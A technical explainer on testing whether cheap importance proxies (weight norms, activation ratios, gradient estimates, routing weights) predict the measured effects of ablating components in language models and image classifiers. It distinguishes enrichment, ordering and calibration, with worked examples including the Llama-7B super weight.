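# Top-k enrichment and calibrated effect size in testing structural proxies for causal importance

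## Components, importance proxies and the three claims an ablation can test

Researchers who study how neural networks work internally often need to know which parts matter most. They can measure this directly by ablation, which means deleting one part, running the network again and recording how much worse it does. Because a large model has hundreds of thousands of parts, people usually start with a score that is easy to compute for every part, then ablate the parts that score highest. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, applied such a score to one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open language model. Deleting the part ranked second out of 2,048 raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.2%, while deleting the part ranked fourth raised it by 287%.

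The score worked well here as a search tool, since it ranked a component whose deletion nearly quadruples the model's error in the top 0.2% of the list. But it ranked that component below one whose deletion does almost no harm, and its values did not predict that the effects of the two deletions would differ by a factor of 130.

### Rows and channels of a feed-forward layer

The parts in this example are rows of a weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds an update to that vector. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and recent models mostly use a gated version that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed. Three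 matrices make up the layer: the gate, up and down projections. For an incoming vector $h$, the layer computes

$$z = W_{\text{up}}h, \qquad g = W_{\text{gate}}h, \qquad u = \sigma(g)\odot z, \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}u,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\sigma(x)$ is $x$ times the logistic sigmoid of $x$. A strongly negative gate value $g_i$ pushes hidden unit $u_i$ towards zero, whatever $z_i$ is; a large positive one lets $z_i$ through, scaled by the gate. The down-projection then mixes the hidden units into the update $y$.

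*Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B as its main model. In this model, $h$ and $y$ have 4,096 coordinates and $u$ has 14,336, so the down-projection is a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix. One can divide it into rows or columns.

A row of the down-projection holds 14,336 weights and produces one coordinate of the output, $y_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}[k,i]\,u_i$. Setting row $k$ to zero leaves this layer's hidden units and its other 4,095 output coordinates unchanged, but the layer no longer adds anything to coordinate $k$ of the residual stream.

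A channel is one hidden unit and its 12,288 weights, which make up row $i$ of the gate projection, row $i$ of the up-projection and column $i$ of the down-projection. Deleting it subtracts $u_i$ times its down-projection column from $y$, which can shift all 4,096 output coordinates a little. Row $k$ and channel $i$ share exactly one weight, $W_{\text{down}}[k,i]$, so evidence about rows is not evidence about channels, even when both come from the same matrix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers for the 8B model, which makes 131,072 rows and 458,752 channels. A "component" is a row, a channel or any other part that one can delete and score, such as a single weight, an attention head or an edge between two parts.

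### Ablation and effect size

Ablation means deleting or overwriting a component and measuring the change in the model's output or loss. Tzanakakis and colleagues multiply a row by $1-\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=0.5$ halves it and $\varepsilon=1$ removes it. They then run the model on a fixed set of texts and restore the row. Others replace the component's activation with its activation on a different prompt instead of with zero, and this choice can change the result.

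The effect size is the measured change. With $L_0$ for the loss of the intact model and $L_\varepsilon$ for the loss after the intervention, Tzanakakis and colleagues report

$$R_\varepsilon = \frac{L_\varepsilon-L_0}{L_0}.$$

A language model's loss is usually the mean negative log-probability of the next token, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so relative loss is a compressed scale. At a hypothetical baseline loss of 2.5, perplexity is about 12. A 2.2% rise in loss increases perplexity to about 13, while a 287% rise increases it to about 16,000, at which point the model is useless.

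The formula keeps the sign because some deletions lower the loss. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes signed importance from absolute importance. A component whose removal improves the model ranks last under the signed version but may rank high under the absolute one. Calling a component important therefore requires choosing between the two versions and naming a threshold. Both SmolLM2 rows are important at a threshold of a 1% rise in loss, but only the row in fourth place is important at 10%.

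### Why people use proxies

Every ablation requires at least one run of the model. Molchanov and colleagues used the name "oracle" for the exhaustive procedure of ablating each remaining component in turn, and they ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps. Ablating every channel of Llama-3.1-8B once would take more than five days at one second per run. Finer components require far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each neuron at each token position as a separate component, and count 2.7 billion of them in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

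A proxy is a cheap score that stands in for the measured effect. Proxies differ in what one needs in order to compute them.

Structural proxies use only the weights. The simplest is the norm of a row of weights. Another, used by Molchanov and colleagues, is the mean squared weight of a convolutional kernel. These scores are the same for every input, so they cannot reflect whether the inputs ever strongly activate the component.

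Activation-based proxies also require a forward pass over some sample text. The SmolLM2 example uses one such proxy, the activation ratio, which is a row's largest absolute output on the sample divided by the median of these maxima over all rows in the layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues describe rows with a high ratio as structurally prominent, but the ratio can't be computed from weights alone. An activation-based score measures how strong a signal is, but not what later layers do with it.

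Gradient-based proxies also run the model backwards, to find how steeply the loss changes as each component's output changes. Multiplying that slope by the distance the ablation would move the output gives a first-order estimate of the effect. When the ablation sets an output $h_i$ to zero, the estimate of the absolute change in loss is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial h_i}\,h_i\right|,$$

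with $\mathcal{C}$ for the loss. One backward pass supplies the slopes for all components at once. In attribution patching, the variant that Kramár and colleagues study, two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts replace a separate run for each component. The weak point is the straight line. A slope at the current output may be a poor guide to what happens when the output moves a long way.

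The proxies differ only modestly in compute when compared with the compute needed to ablate every component. On Llama-3.1-8B with a single A100 GPU, Cherilyn and Safaai needed about 8 minutes to collect activations and about 15 minutes to collect gradients as well. Ranking channels by weight size required no data.

Proxies also differ in their units, which matters when testing whether they predict the size of an effect. A gradient estimate of this kind is a predicted change in loss, so one can compare it directly with the measured change. A norm of 3 or an activation ratio of 60 doesn't predict a specific change in loss until someone fits a conversion between the two scales.

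### Enrichment, ordering and calibration

Tzanakakis and colleagues conclude that prominence in their models is "an enrichment signal, not a calibrated measure of functional criticality". They distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse, one about enrichment and one about calibration. A third claim, about order, lies between them.

Enrichment is the claim that the top of the list holds more important components than chance would put there. Suppose a layer has $N$ components, $M$ of them important at the stated threshold, and the $k$ highest-scored components include $H$ of the important ones. Then

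$$\text{base rate}=\frac{M}{N},\quad \text{precision at }k=\frac{H}{k},\quad \text{recall at }k=\frac{H}{M},\quad \text{enrichment factor}=\frac{H/k}{M/N}.$$

An enrichment factor of 1 means that the score did no better than a random draw. If 4 of 2,048 rows are important and the top ten include 3 of them, precision is 30%, recall is 75% and the enrichment factor is about 154. The factor is this large because the base rate is so low, and it is fragile because each hit in the top ten adds about 51. Its maximum is the smaller of $N/M$ and $N/k$, so factors from studies with different base rates or different $k$ are not comparable without the underlying counts.

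These quantities also require different numbers of ablations. Precision at $k$ takes $k$ runs. Estimating the base rate takes a random sample of the remaining components. That sample must be large, because 100 rows drawn at random from the layer in this example would include an important row less than one time in five. Exact recall requires measuring the effect of every component.

Ordering is the claim that a higher score means a larger effect. Spearman's coefficient is the usual measure. One ranks the components by score and again by measured effect, and correlates the two sets of ranks; without ties this comes to

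$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between component $i$'s two ranks. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and stretching or squeezing the score leaves it unchanged so long as the order stays the same. Molchanov and colleagues used it to compare weight, activation and gradient scores with their oracle.

Over a whole layer, the coefficient can mislead badly because it weights every component equally and most components do almost nothing. Suppose again that 4 of 2,048 rows are important. A score that ranks those 4 first in the right order and shuffles the rest at random has an expected $\rho$ of about 0.006. A score that orders the 2,044 unimportant rows perfectly but ranks the 4 important ones last has a $\rho$ of 0.988 and a recall of zero. Cherilyn and Safaai describe the single-channel effects in their own work as sparse and noisy, so they prefer to check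 whether the top of the list contains the damaging channels. That is sensible for their purpose, but it tests enrichment and doesn't test ordering. Reporting a correlation within the top of the list alongside the enrichment factor would cover both.

Calibration is the claim that the score predicts the size of the effect. To test it, one regresses the measured effect $\Delta_i$ on the predicted effect $\hat\Delta_i$:

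$$\Delta_i = \alpha + \beta\,\hat\Delta_i + \text{error}.$$

A calibrated proxy has a slope $\beta$ near 1 and an intercept $\alpha$ near 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports a slope of 0.531 for a gradient estimate whose predictions were about twice the measured effects. A positive intercept means that ablation does damage even where the proxy predicts none. Slope and intercept describe only the average, and individual points can scatter widely even around a perfect line, so one also needs the typical error of a single prediction.

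That error must be measured on components that were not used to fit the conversion, because the error on the fitted components tends to be too low. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) recommends starting with the measurements that take the least computation, testing them on held-out interventions at the intended strength, and correcting any simple mismatch of scale before trying anything more elaborate. The strength matters because a conversion that works for halving a row may fail for deleting it.

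A common measure of the error is the mean absolute error, the average of $|\Delta_i-\hat\Delta_i|$. It can be misleadingly small in layers where nearly every row is inert. If one row in 2,048 has an effect of 300% and the others have none, a proxy that predicts zero for every row has a mean absolute error of only 0.15 percentage points. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also reports the summed error as a share of the summed effects, and on that measure the all-zero prediction has an error of 100%.

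Exact effect sizes imply the exact order of components, and the exact order puts the most damaging components on top. When scores are imperfect, progress on one claim need not bring progress on another. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues lowered the mean absolute error of attribution patching by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for extra exact measurements. Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect with either method, so it had almost no room to improve.

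### What each decision requires

Someone choosing components for closer inspection needs little besides enrichment. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a prefilter for this purpose. They work down the list from the highest estimate, patching each component to measure its effect properly. Ranking errors within the list lead to some extra runs, but errors in the estimated sizes do no harm because the measurements replace the estimates. Recall matters more than precision for this use, since the procedure misses any important component that ranks too low to be reached. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on the effects they may have missed.

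Pruning shrinks a network by removing the components it needs least, so it depends on their ordering. The relevant end of the ranking is the bottom, where the cuts begin, and a high enrichment factor at the top does not guarantee that low-scored components are safe to remove. Exact effect sizes are unnecessary if the engineer measures the loss during pruning and stops when it has risen too far. Molchanov and colleagues removed one feature map at a time and recomputed the scores after further training, which limited the harm from any ordering error before the next correction.

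A proxy must be calibrated to estimate the damage from an ablation without running it. An engineer who promises that a deletion will raise the loss by less than 1%, or a researcher who claims that one row matters ten times as much as another, relies on the predicted values themselves, and neither a high enrichment factor nor a high $\rho$ shows that those values are accurate. Even a calibrated proxy is not enough for several deletions at once, because adding up its predictions assumes that the effects are additive.

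## Why a proxy can find important rows and still misjudge their effects

A proxy can do much better on one of enrichment, ordering and calibration than on the others, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a layer has 1,000 rows, 10 of which are important, meaning that deleting any one of them raises the loss by more than 1%. A researcher scores all 1,000 rows with a proxy, ablates the 20 with the highest scores, and finds that six of them are important.

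### One layer, two proxies

Precision at 20 is 6/20, or 0.30. The base rate is 10/1,000, or 0.01, so the enrichment factor is 30. Recall is 6/10, or 0.6. The enrichment factor could not have exceeded 50, because a top 20 with all 10 important rows would have a precision of 0.5. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the six hits, because 20 rows drawn at random would include 0.2 important rows on average and would include six or more about six times in a billion.

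Now suppose the proxy contains no other information. The six hits lie in random places within the top 20, the four missed rows could be anywhere below, and the 990 unimportant rows are in random order. Spearman's coefficient is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the variance of one set. The six hits sit about 490 places above the middle of the list by score and about 495 above it by effect. They contribute $6\times490\times495\approx1.46$ million to the sum of products, and the other 994 rows together subtract about 5,000. Hence

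$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]\approx\frac{1{,}450{,}000/1{,}000}{(1{,}000^2-1)/12}\approx0.017.$$

Shuffling 1,000 rows at random gives coefficients with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so in almost three layers out of ten this proxy would have a negative $\rho$. A researcher who looked only at the coefficient would discard a proxy that finds six important rows in 20 ablations. Finding six by ablating rows in random order would take about 546 ablations on average.

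The enrichment calculation uses only whether a row is above or below the threshold, so the factor doesn't reflect the size of the effect. If the six hits raise the loss by 1.1% each, the factor is 30, and it would still be 30 if one of them raised the loss by 300%.

The opposite failure takes a much better proxy. Let it put 999 rows in exactly the right order and make a single mistake, placing the most damaging row at rank 500 instead of first. That row is 499 places out, and 499 others each move up by one, so

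$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(499^2+499)}{1{,}000\,(1{,}000^2-1)}\approx0.9985.$$

Even if the proxy ranked the misplaced row last, $\rho$ would be 0.994. The enrichment factor is also high, at 45 out of a possible 50, because the top 20 hold nine of the 10 important rows. But suppose ablating the misplaced row raises the loss by 300% and ablating each of the other nine raises it by 2%. The top 20 then account for only 18 of the 318 percentage points of loss increase from ablating the important rows individually, or less than 6%. Ablating a further 100 rows at random from the rest of the layer would miss the misplaced row about nine times in ten.

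Chemists have met the same problem in virtual screening, where a program scores a large library of molecules and a laboratory tests only the most promising. *DOCKSTRING* (2021), a benchmark for such programs, points out that the enrichment factor evaluates only the top molecules, while regression metrics depend on the predictions for all of them. *Regression Enrichment Surfaces* (Clyde, Duan and Stevens, 2020) compares four models in a worked example with about 50,000 data points. The model with the lowest squared error, which also tied for the highest $r^2$ at 0.82, was the only one whose top 10% of predictions missed some of the best drugs. The other three included them all, although two of them had a lower $r^2$, at 0.76 and 0.74. But the low-error model was the best at much stricter cutoffs, so the choice between proxies can depend on how many items can be tested.

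### How the base rate limits the enrichment factor

Suppose the researcher with the factor of 30 lowers the threshold from a 1% rise in loss to 0.1%, and 200 of the 1,000 rows now count as important, for a base rate of 0.2. If all of the top 20 rows were important, the enrichment factor would be 1/0.2, or 5. The six earlier hits still count, so the factor is at least 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. It has therefore dropped from 30 to between 1.5 and 5, although the proxy, the list and the measured effects haven't changed.

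Enrichment factors from studies with different base rates are not comparable. If 20% of all rows are important, a factor of 5 means that every row in the top-k list is important, whereas if only 1% are important, a factor of 30 means that 70% of the listed rows are not.

The enrichment factor is a standard measure in virtual screening. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) uses it alongside the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen active molecule ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. For the proxy with six hits in its top 20, the probability that a random important row ranks above a random unimportant one is 0.79, well above the 0.5 expected from a random order. Unlike Spearman's coefficient, this area doesn't depend on how the 990 unimportant rows rank among themselves. It also doesn't depend on how the important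 rows rank among themselves, so it can't replace a correlation within the top of the list.

In *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening Models*, Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024) tried to remove the ceiling on the enrichment factor. DUD-E, a widely used test set, has an average of 61 decoys for each active molecule, so the factor cannot rise much above 60. They estimate that a program would need a factor of around 1,000 to compete with laboratory screening of random compounds. Their alternative divides the share of known actives that score above a cutoff by the share of random molecules that do, and its maximum depends only on how strict the cutoff is. At a cutoff of 0.1%, the best model they re-analysed scored 42 on the old formula and 77 on the new one.

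This repair does little for a layer of a neural network. The chemists' ceiling is low because actives are far more common in their test set than in a real library. In the layer with 200 important rows, the important rows really are that common. The top 20 rows are 2% of the layer and can include at most 20 of the 200 important rows, or 10%, so the maximum enrichment is again 10% divided by 2%, or 5.

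Clyde and colleagues instead divide the number of hits by the largest number possible. That gives 0.6 for the six hits out of 10, and 1 for a perfect list at either threshold. But the ratio expected by chance now changes with the threshold, from 0.02 at the strict one to 0.2 at the loose one, so this ratio should be reported with the underlying counts too.

Base rates also matter when a researcher wants to know which kinds of component fill the top of a list. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They scored the edges of each model by attribution patching, where an edge carries the output of one component to the input of another, and kept the top 400. Attention heads and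 MLPs (another name for feed-forward layers) dominate the list, but they are also the most common components. So for each type $c$ Li and colleagues calculated

$$r_c=\frac{f_c^{\text{top}}}{f_c^{\text{model}}},$$

the share of the top 400 edges that have an endpoint of that type, divided by the type's share of all components in the model. This is an enrichment factor in which "belongs to type $c$" takes the place of "is important". The correction raises the standing of the MLPs, and raises that of the logits, the model's final output scores, even more.

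Li and colleagues read any $r_c$ above 1 as selection beyond chance. This is only roughly right, because the numerator counts edges and the denominator counts components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, an embedding and a logit node. If each head has separate query, key and value inputs, as is usual, the MLPs make up 7.6% of the components but receive only 3.1% of the roughly 32,500 edges. Drawing edges at random and classifying them by destination would therefore give the MLPs an $r_c$ of about 0.4, so an MLP value above 1 is stronger evidence of selection than it appears. Dividing by each type's share of the edges instead would make the value expected by chance equal to 1.

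Li and colleagues also found that corrupting the top 400 edges did more damage than corrupting random ones. When they replaced the signal on all 400 with the signal from a corrupted prompt, performance dropped by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 edges drawn at random. The drop for random edges is surprisingly large, because a random 400 of GPT-2 Small's edges would include only about five of the top 400, and Li and colleagues report elsewhere that the top 400 alone preserve at least 90% of performance when they set all other edges to zero. The difference between replacing signals and setting them to zero may explain the discrepancy. A test that removes 400 edges together supports the claim that the set is enriched for important edges, but it doesn't measure the effect of any single edge.

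### What deleting a row does to the loss

Why should a proxy that finds important rows fail to predict their effects? The answer begins with what a deletion changes. Zeroing a row of the down-projection sets its output for each token, $y$, to zero. Let $g=\partial L/\partial y$ be the slope of the loss with respect to this output and $h=\partial^2L/\partial y^2$ its curvature, both measured in the intact model. Expanding the loss around the intact output gives

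$$\Delta L\approx -g\,y+\tfrac12\,h\,y^2.$$

The $-gy$ term is the gradient estimate from the previous section with its sign kept. Li and colleagues use an edge score of the same form, with the difference between the clean and corrupted activations in place of $y$. The term with $h$ describes how the slope changes as $y$ goes to zero, and gradient estimates omit this term.

If $y=10$, $g=-0.01$ and $h=0.002$, the first- and second-order terms each contribute 0.1, so deleting the row raises the loss by 0.2, twice what a gradient estimate predicts. Halving the row moves the output by 5 instead of 10, which raises the loss by $0.05+0.025=0.075$, or 37.5% of the damage from deletion. Under the expansion, halving does between a quarter and a half of the damage of deletion whenever both terms are positive. The expansion becomes unreliable for large outputs, since the real loss curve need not stay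 close to a parabola that far from the intact value.

A real ablation removes the row's output at every token at once, so the gradient term becomes a sum over tokens, $-\sum_t g_t y_t$, and the curvature term includes products of outputs at different tokens. Training tends to make that sum small, because $\sum_t g_t y_t$ is the rate at which the loss changes when the whole row is scaled up, and gradient descent would already have made any slight rescaling that lowered the training loss. On text similar to the training data, the positive and negative slopes therefore nearly cancel, and most of the damage has to come from curvature and higher-order terms. A gradient estimate summed over tokens may then be close to zero even for a row whose deletion greatly increases the loss. Taking absolute values token by token prevents the cancellation but loses the sign.

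Norms enter the formula through $y$. If $w$ is the row and $u$ the vector of hidden units, then

$$y=w\cdot u=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. All rows in a layer receive the same $u$, so $\lVert u\rVert$ does not help to tell them apart. What differs from row to row is the norm $\lVert w\rVert$, the alignment $\cos\theta$, and the $g$ and $h$ that depend on how later layers use that coordinate. The norm of a row measures only the first of these factors. An activation-based score measures $|y|$, which combines norm and alignment, and a gradient-based score multiplies in $g$.

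### Outliers stand out even when the correlation is weak

Whether one factor is enough depends on how much it varies compared with the others. If one term of the expansion dominates, the damage is a product of factors and its logarithm is a sum. Suppose that across the rows of a layer the natural logarithm of the norm has a standard deviation of 0.1, that the logarithm of all the other factors together has a standard deviation of 1.0, and that the two are independent. Norms then typically differ by about 10%, and the other factors by a multiple of about 2.7. The correlation between log norm and log damage is

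$$r=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+1.0^2}}\approx0.10,$$

so differences in norm account for 1% of the variance in damage. If curvature dominates instead, the norm enters squared and its spread doubles to 0.2, but with the same spread in the other factors the correlation is still only about 0.2.

If one row in a layer of 1,000 has a norm 20 times the usual size, the logarithm of its norm is 3.0 higher, which is 30 standard deviations of log norm and three of log damage. Even with the other factors left to chance, this row is among the 20 most damaging about 82% of the time, compared with 2% for a row picked at random. The norm is now an excellent detector of this one row, although the rank correlation over the layer has barely changed. It remains a poor detector among the ordinary rows, where the 20 largest norms are about 27% above normal and their rows belong to the most damaging 2% only about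 1.7 times as often as chance.

The proxy detects the outlier much more reliably than it estimates the outlier's effect. If the other factors vary by the assumed amount, the 95% range for the outlier's damage runs from about 3 to about 140 times that of a typical row. A researcher could be confident that the row matters but could say little about whether it matters slightly or destroys the model.

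Real norms can contain outliers of this size. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that random rows carried only 3% to 8% of the norm of the candidate row in the same layer, which makes the candidate roughly 12 to 33 times larger, while the other rows with the highest norms were close to inert when deleted. (Their norm belongs to an operator that they build from the gate and up-projection weights as well as the row.)

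The calculation assumes that the factors are independent, but training could make them positively or negatively correlated. Later layers might learn to rely on a coordinate with a strong signal, which would make large norms more informative than in the calculation, or they might learn to scale such a coordinate down, which would make large norms less informative.

### Weight size and importance in image classifiers

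If the argument is right, weight size should track importance better when weight sizes are more spread out. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying the number of hidden neurons from 5 to 200 and the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They trained 10 networks for each setting. They then compared each neuron's Shapley value with a structural proxy, the mean absolute size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

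A Shapley value is an average over many ablations. Take the neurons in a random order, add them one at a time to a network in which all of them are off, and record how much each raises the accuracy when it joins. For neuron $i$ the average over all orders is

$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\bigl[V(S_i(R)\cup\{i\})-V(S_i(R))\bigr],$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons, $V$ is the accuracy with a given set of neurons active and $S_i(R)$ is the set that comes before $i$ in order $R$. In practice one samples orders. The result can differ sharply from a single ablation. Suppose two neurons do the same job, and accuracy is 90% with either or both of them and 10% with neither. Deleting one costs nothing, so each has an effect size of zero, but each has a Shapley value of 40 percentage points.

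Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between weight size and importance in unregularised networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required. The correlation rose in wider networks. With L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights to almost zero by penalising their absolute size, the correlation was high at every width. They suggest that every neuron contributes in a network of barely sufficient size, whereas a wider or regularised one relies on a few neurons with large weights.

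Both observations fit the variance argument. A penalty that leaves some neurons with almost no weight widens the spread of weight sizes. If the spread in log norm grows from 0.1 to 2.0 while the spread of the other factors stays at 1.0, the expected correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.89. The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because regularisation changes the other factors too.

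The high correlation under L1 also does not establish that weight size orders the working neurons correctly. In regularised networks of 200 neurons, removing the 160 that contributed least left accuracy unchanged, while removing the top 40 reduced it to chance. A proxy that only separated the 40 working neurons from the 160 idle ones, and ordered each group at random, would have an expected Spearman coefficient of 0.48. Testing the order of the working neurons requires computing the correlation among those 40 alone.

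Single weights in larger image classifiers show weaker enrichment. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights by absolute size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. At best, the top 10% of the two lists overlapped by slightly more than 25%. Unrelated lists would overlap by 10%, so the best enrichment factor is about 2.5 out of a possible 10. Part of the shortfall is probably noise. Setting one weight to zero in a large network changes accuracy so little that the ranking by accuracy is unreliable, which pulls the overlap towards chance however good the proxy is. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider the results from their smallest network, LeNet-5, the most trustworthy.

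Chen and colleagues also deleted whole bands of weights and retrained what was left. Two deeper networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, recovered from the loss of any band except the largest 10% of weights. When they divided that 10% further, the lasting damage came mainly from deleting a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks could almost fully compensate for losing the rest. Again, a few outliers mattered in a group of large weights that mostly did not. However, the study reports no variance estimates, and deleting a band is a different intervention from deleting one weight.

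### Routing weight and the cost of removing a path

Weights that a model computes for each input can also misrepresent effects. In an architecture with Block Attention Residuals, the input to each attention or feed-forward sublayer is a weighted average of earlier states of the network. These routing weights add up to 1 and can be read directly. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether a large weight is a sign that the model depends on that source. The test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, which had to pick the word paired with a given name from four options, over 200 prompts. Javadov set the routing weight of one group of sources to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

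The sources form four groups: the token embedding, the block of layers in progress ("current"), the block completed just before it ("previous") and all earlier completed blocks ("older"). The table lists the average weights beside the measured effects, in order of weight.

| Source and receiving sublayer | Average routing weight | Fall in log-probability when removed | Fall per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
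| Current, feed-forward | 0.603 | 1.254 | 2.1 |
| Older, attention | 0.368 | 1.885 | 5.1 |
| Current, attention | 0.338 | 2.444 | 7.2 |
| Embedding, feed-forward | 0.228 | 6.382 | 28.0 |
| Embedding, attention | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.7 |
| Previous, attention | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| Previous, feed-forward | 0.085 | 0.064 | 0.8 |
| Older, feed-forward | 0.083 | −0.193 | −2.3 |

Javadov describes a sharp dissociation between weight and causal importance, and in both kinds of sublayer the source with the largest weight is not the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most. Yet routing weight does well on enrichment. With a threshold of 1 on the fall in log-probability, four of the eight paths are important, and they are the four with the largest weights. Precision at 4 is therefore 1, and the enrichment factor is 2, the highest possible when half the paths are important. Weight also ranks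 the eight paths fairly well, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.74.

The proxy predicts effect sizes poorly. Among the four important paths, the measured fall per unit of weight varies by a factor of 13. The best straight line through all eight points predicts a fall of 1.4 for the path from the embedding to the feed-forward sublayers, but the measured fall is 6.4. For the path with the largest weight, it predicts 2.7, but the measured fall is 1.3. These errors are on the points used to fit the line, so predictions for new paths would probably be worse.

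A short calculation shows which factors the routing weight leaves out. If a group of sources has weight $\alpha$ and average state $s$, and the sublayer's full input is $x$, then removing the group and rescaling the rest changes the input by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(x-s).$$

The effect of removing a state depends on its weight, how much it differs from the mixture, and how sensitive the sublayer is to a change in that direction. In the feed-forward sublayers, the multiplier $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, calculated from average weights, is about five times as large for the current block as for the embedding, but removing the current block causes only about one-fifth as much measured damage. Averaging over depth also hides differences between layers, because nearly all the damage from removing the embedding arises in the first third of them.

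These numbers come from one trained model on one artificial task, which it answered correctly 54% of the time. Javadov also averaged the routing weights only over prompts the model answered correctly, but measured the damage from removing blocks over all 200. A control model of the same size avoids some of these complications. Its routing weights follow a fixed formula, which gives the current block an average weight of 0.840 in both kinds of sublayer. The damage from removing that block was 2.6 in the attention sublayers and 8.8 in the feed-forward sublayers, so no conversion from weight to damage could be right for both.

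## Single critical weights among thousands of large ones

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted one of the roughly seven billion weights of Llama-7B, and the model stopped producing coherent text. When they kept that weight, which they call a super weight, and deleted the 7,000 other largest weights together, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Tzanakakis and colleagues started from this result when they asked whether a row's prominence predicts how much deleting it damages the model.

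### Locating a super weight in one forward pass

The super weight of Llama-7B is in the down-projection of layer 2 (counting from 0), at row 3968 and column 7003. Each output coordinate of the down-projection is a sum of thousands of terms, $y_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}[k,i]\,u_i$, and normally no single term dominates. But if one hidden unit $u_i$ is far larger than the others, and the weight that multiplies it in row $k$ is also unusually large, then $y_k\approx W_{\text{down}}[k,i]\,u_i$. The down-projection then has a spike at position $i$ of its input and another at position $k$ of its output. The search uses these positions to find the weight's column and row.

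To find a critical weight, one runs the model on a single prompt and records the largest absolute value entering and leaving the down-projection in every layer. In Llama-7B both maxima jump at layer 2. The input spike is at hidden unit 7003 and the output spike at coordinate 3968, so the candidate is $W_{\text{down}}[3968,7003]$. Setting this weight to zero shrinks the output spike by 75%. One then repeats the search on the altered model until the very large activations have mostly gone.

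Yu and colleagues call the output spike a super activation. After layer 2 adds it to the residual stream, it keeps the same magnitude through all later layers. The researchers call their method data-free because it needs no dataset, but it does need a prompt, so it is an activation-based proxy.

### One weight against 7,000

The table gives their results for Llama-7B. The last column converts WikiText-2 perplexity into the relative rise in loss.

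| Intervention | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Relative rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 7.08 | 5.67 | – |
| Delete the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 7.57 | 6.08 | 4% |
| Delete the super weight | 35.1% | 764 | 1,211 | 309% |
| Delete the super weight, restore the super activation | 50.1% | 476 | 721 | 279% |

Guessing would score about 30% on average. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Yu and colleagues also found that the damaged model shifts probability towards very common words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

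The last row of the table shows a test of whether the spike explains the damage. Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the super activation where it first appears, and they estimate that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That estimate may be too high, because the restored scores on two of the seven tasks equal the intact model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is 31%. Measured by loss, the recovery is only about 10%. The weight affects coordinate 3968 at every token, whereas the super activation is a single value, typically at the first token. The spike is therefore excellent for locating the weight, but it accounts for only part of the weight's effect.

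Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weights of four models by factors between 0 and 3. The best factor raised average accuracy by 0.04 to 0.39 points, while a factor of 0 lowered Llama-7B's accuracy by 35 points. Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss, but these results are consistent with a slope near zero at the learned value, where a gradient estimate is a poor guide to the effect of deletion.

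### Weight size has high enrichment and tiny precision

Deleting all 7,000 other weights raised the loss by 4%. Unless some of their effects cancelled, none of them alone reaches a 10% threshold, and at most four reach 1%. Yu and colleagues report that some of the 7,000 are larger than the super weight, but do not give its exact rank. If it is in the top 7,001, precision at 7,001 is 1/7,001, or 0.014%, at the 10% threshold. A researcher who deleted weights one at a time, from the largest down, might have to go through thousands of harmless ones before reaching the super weight.

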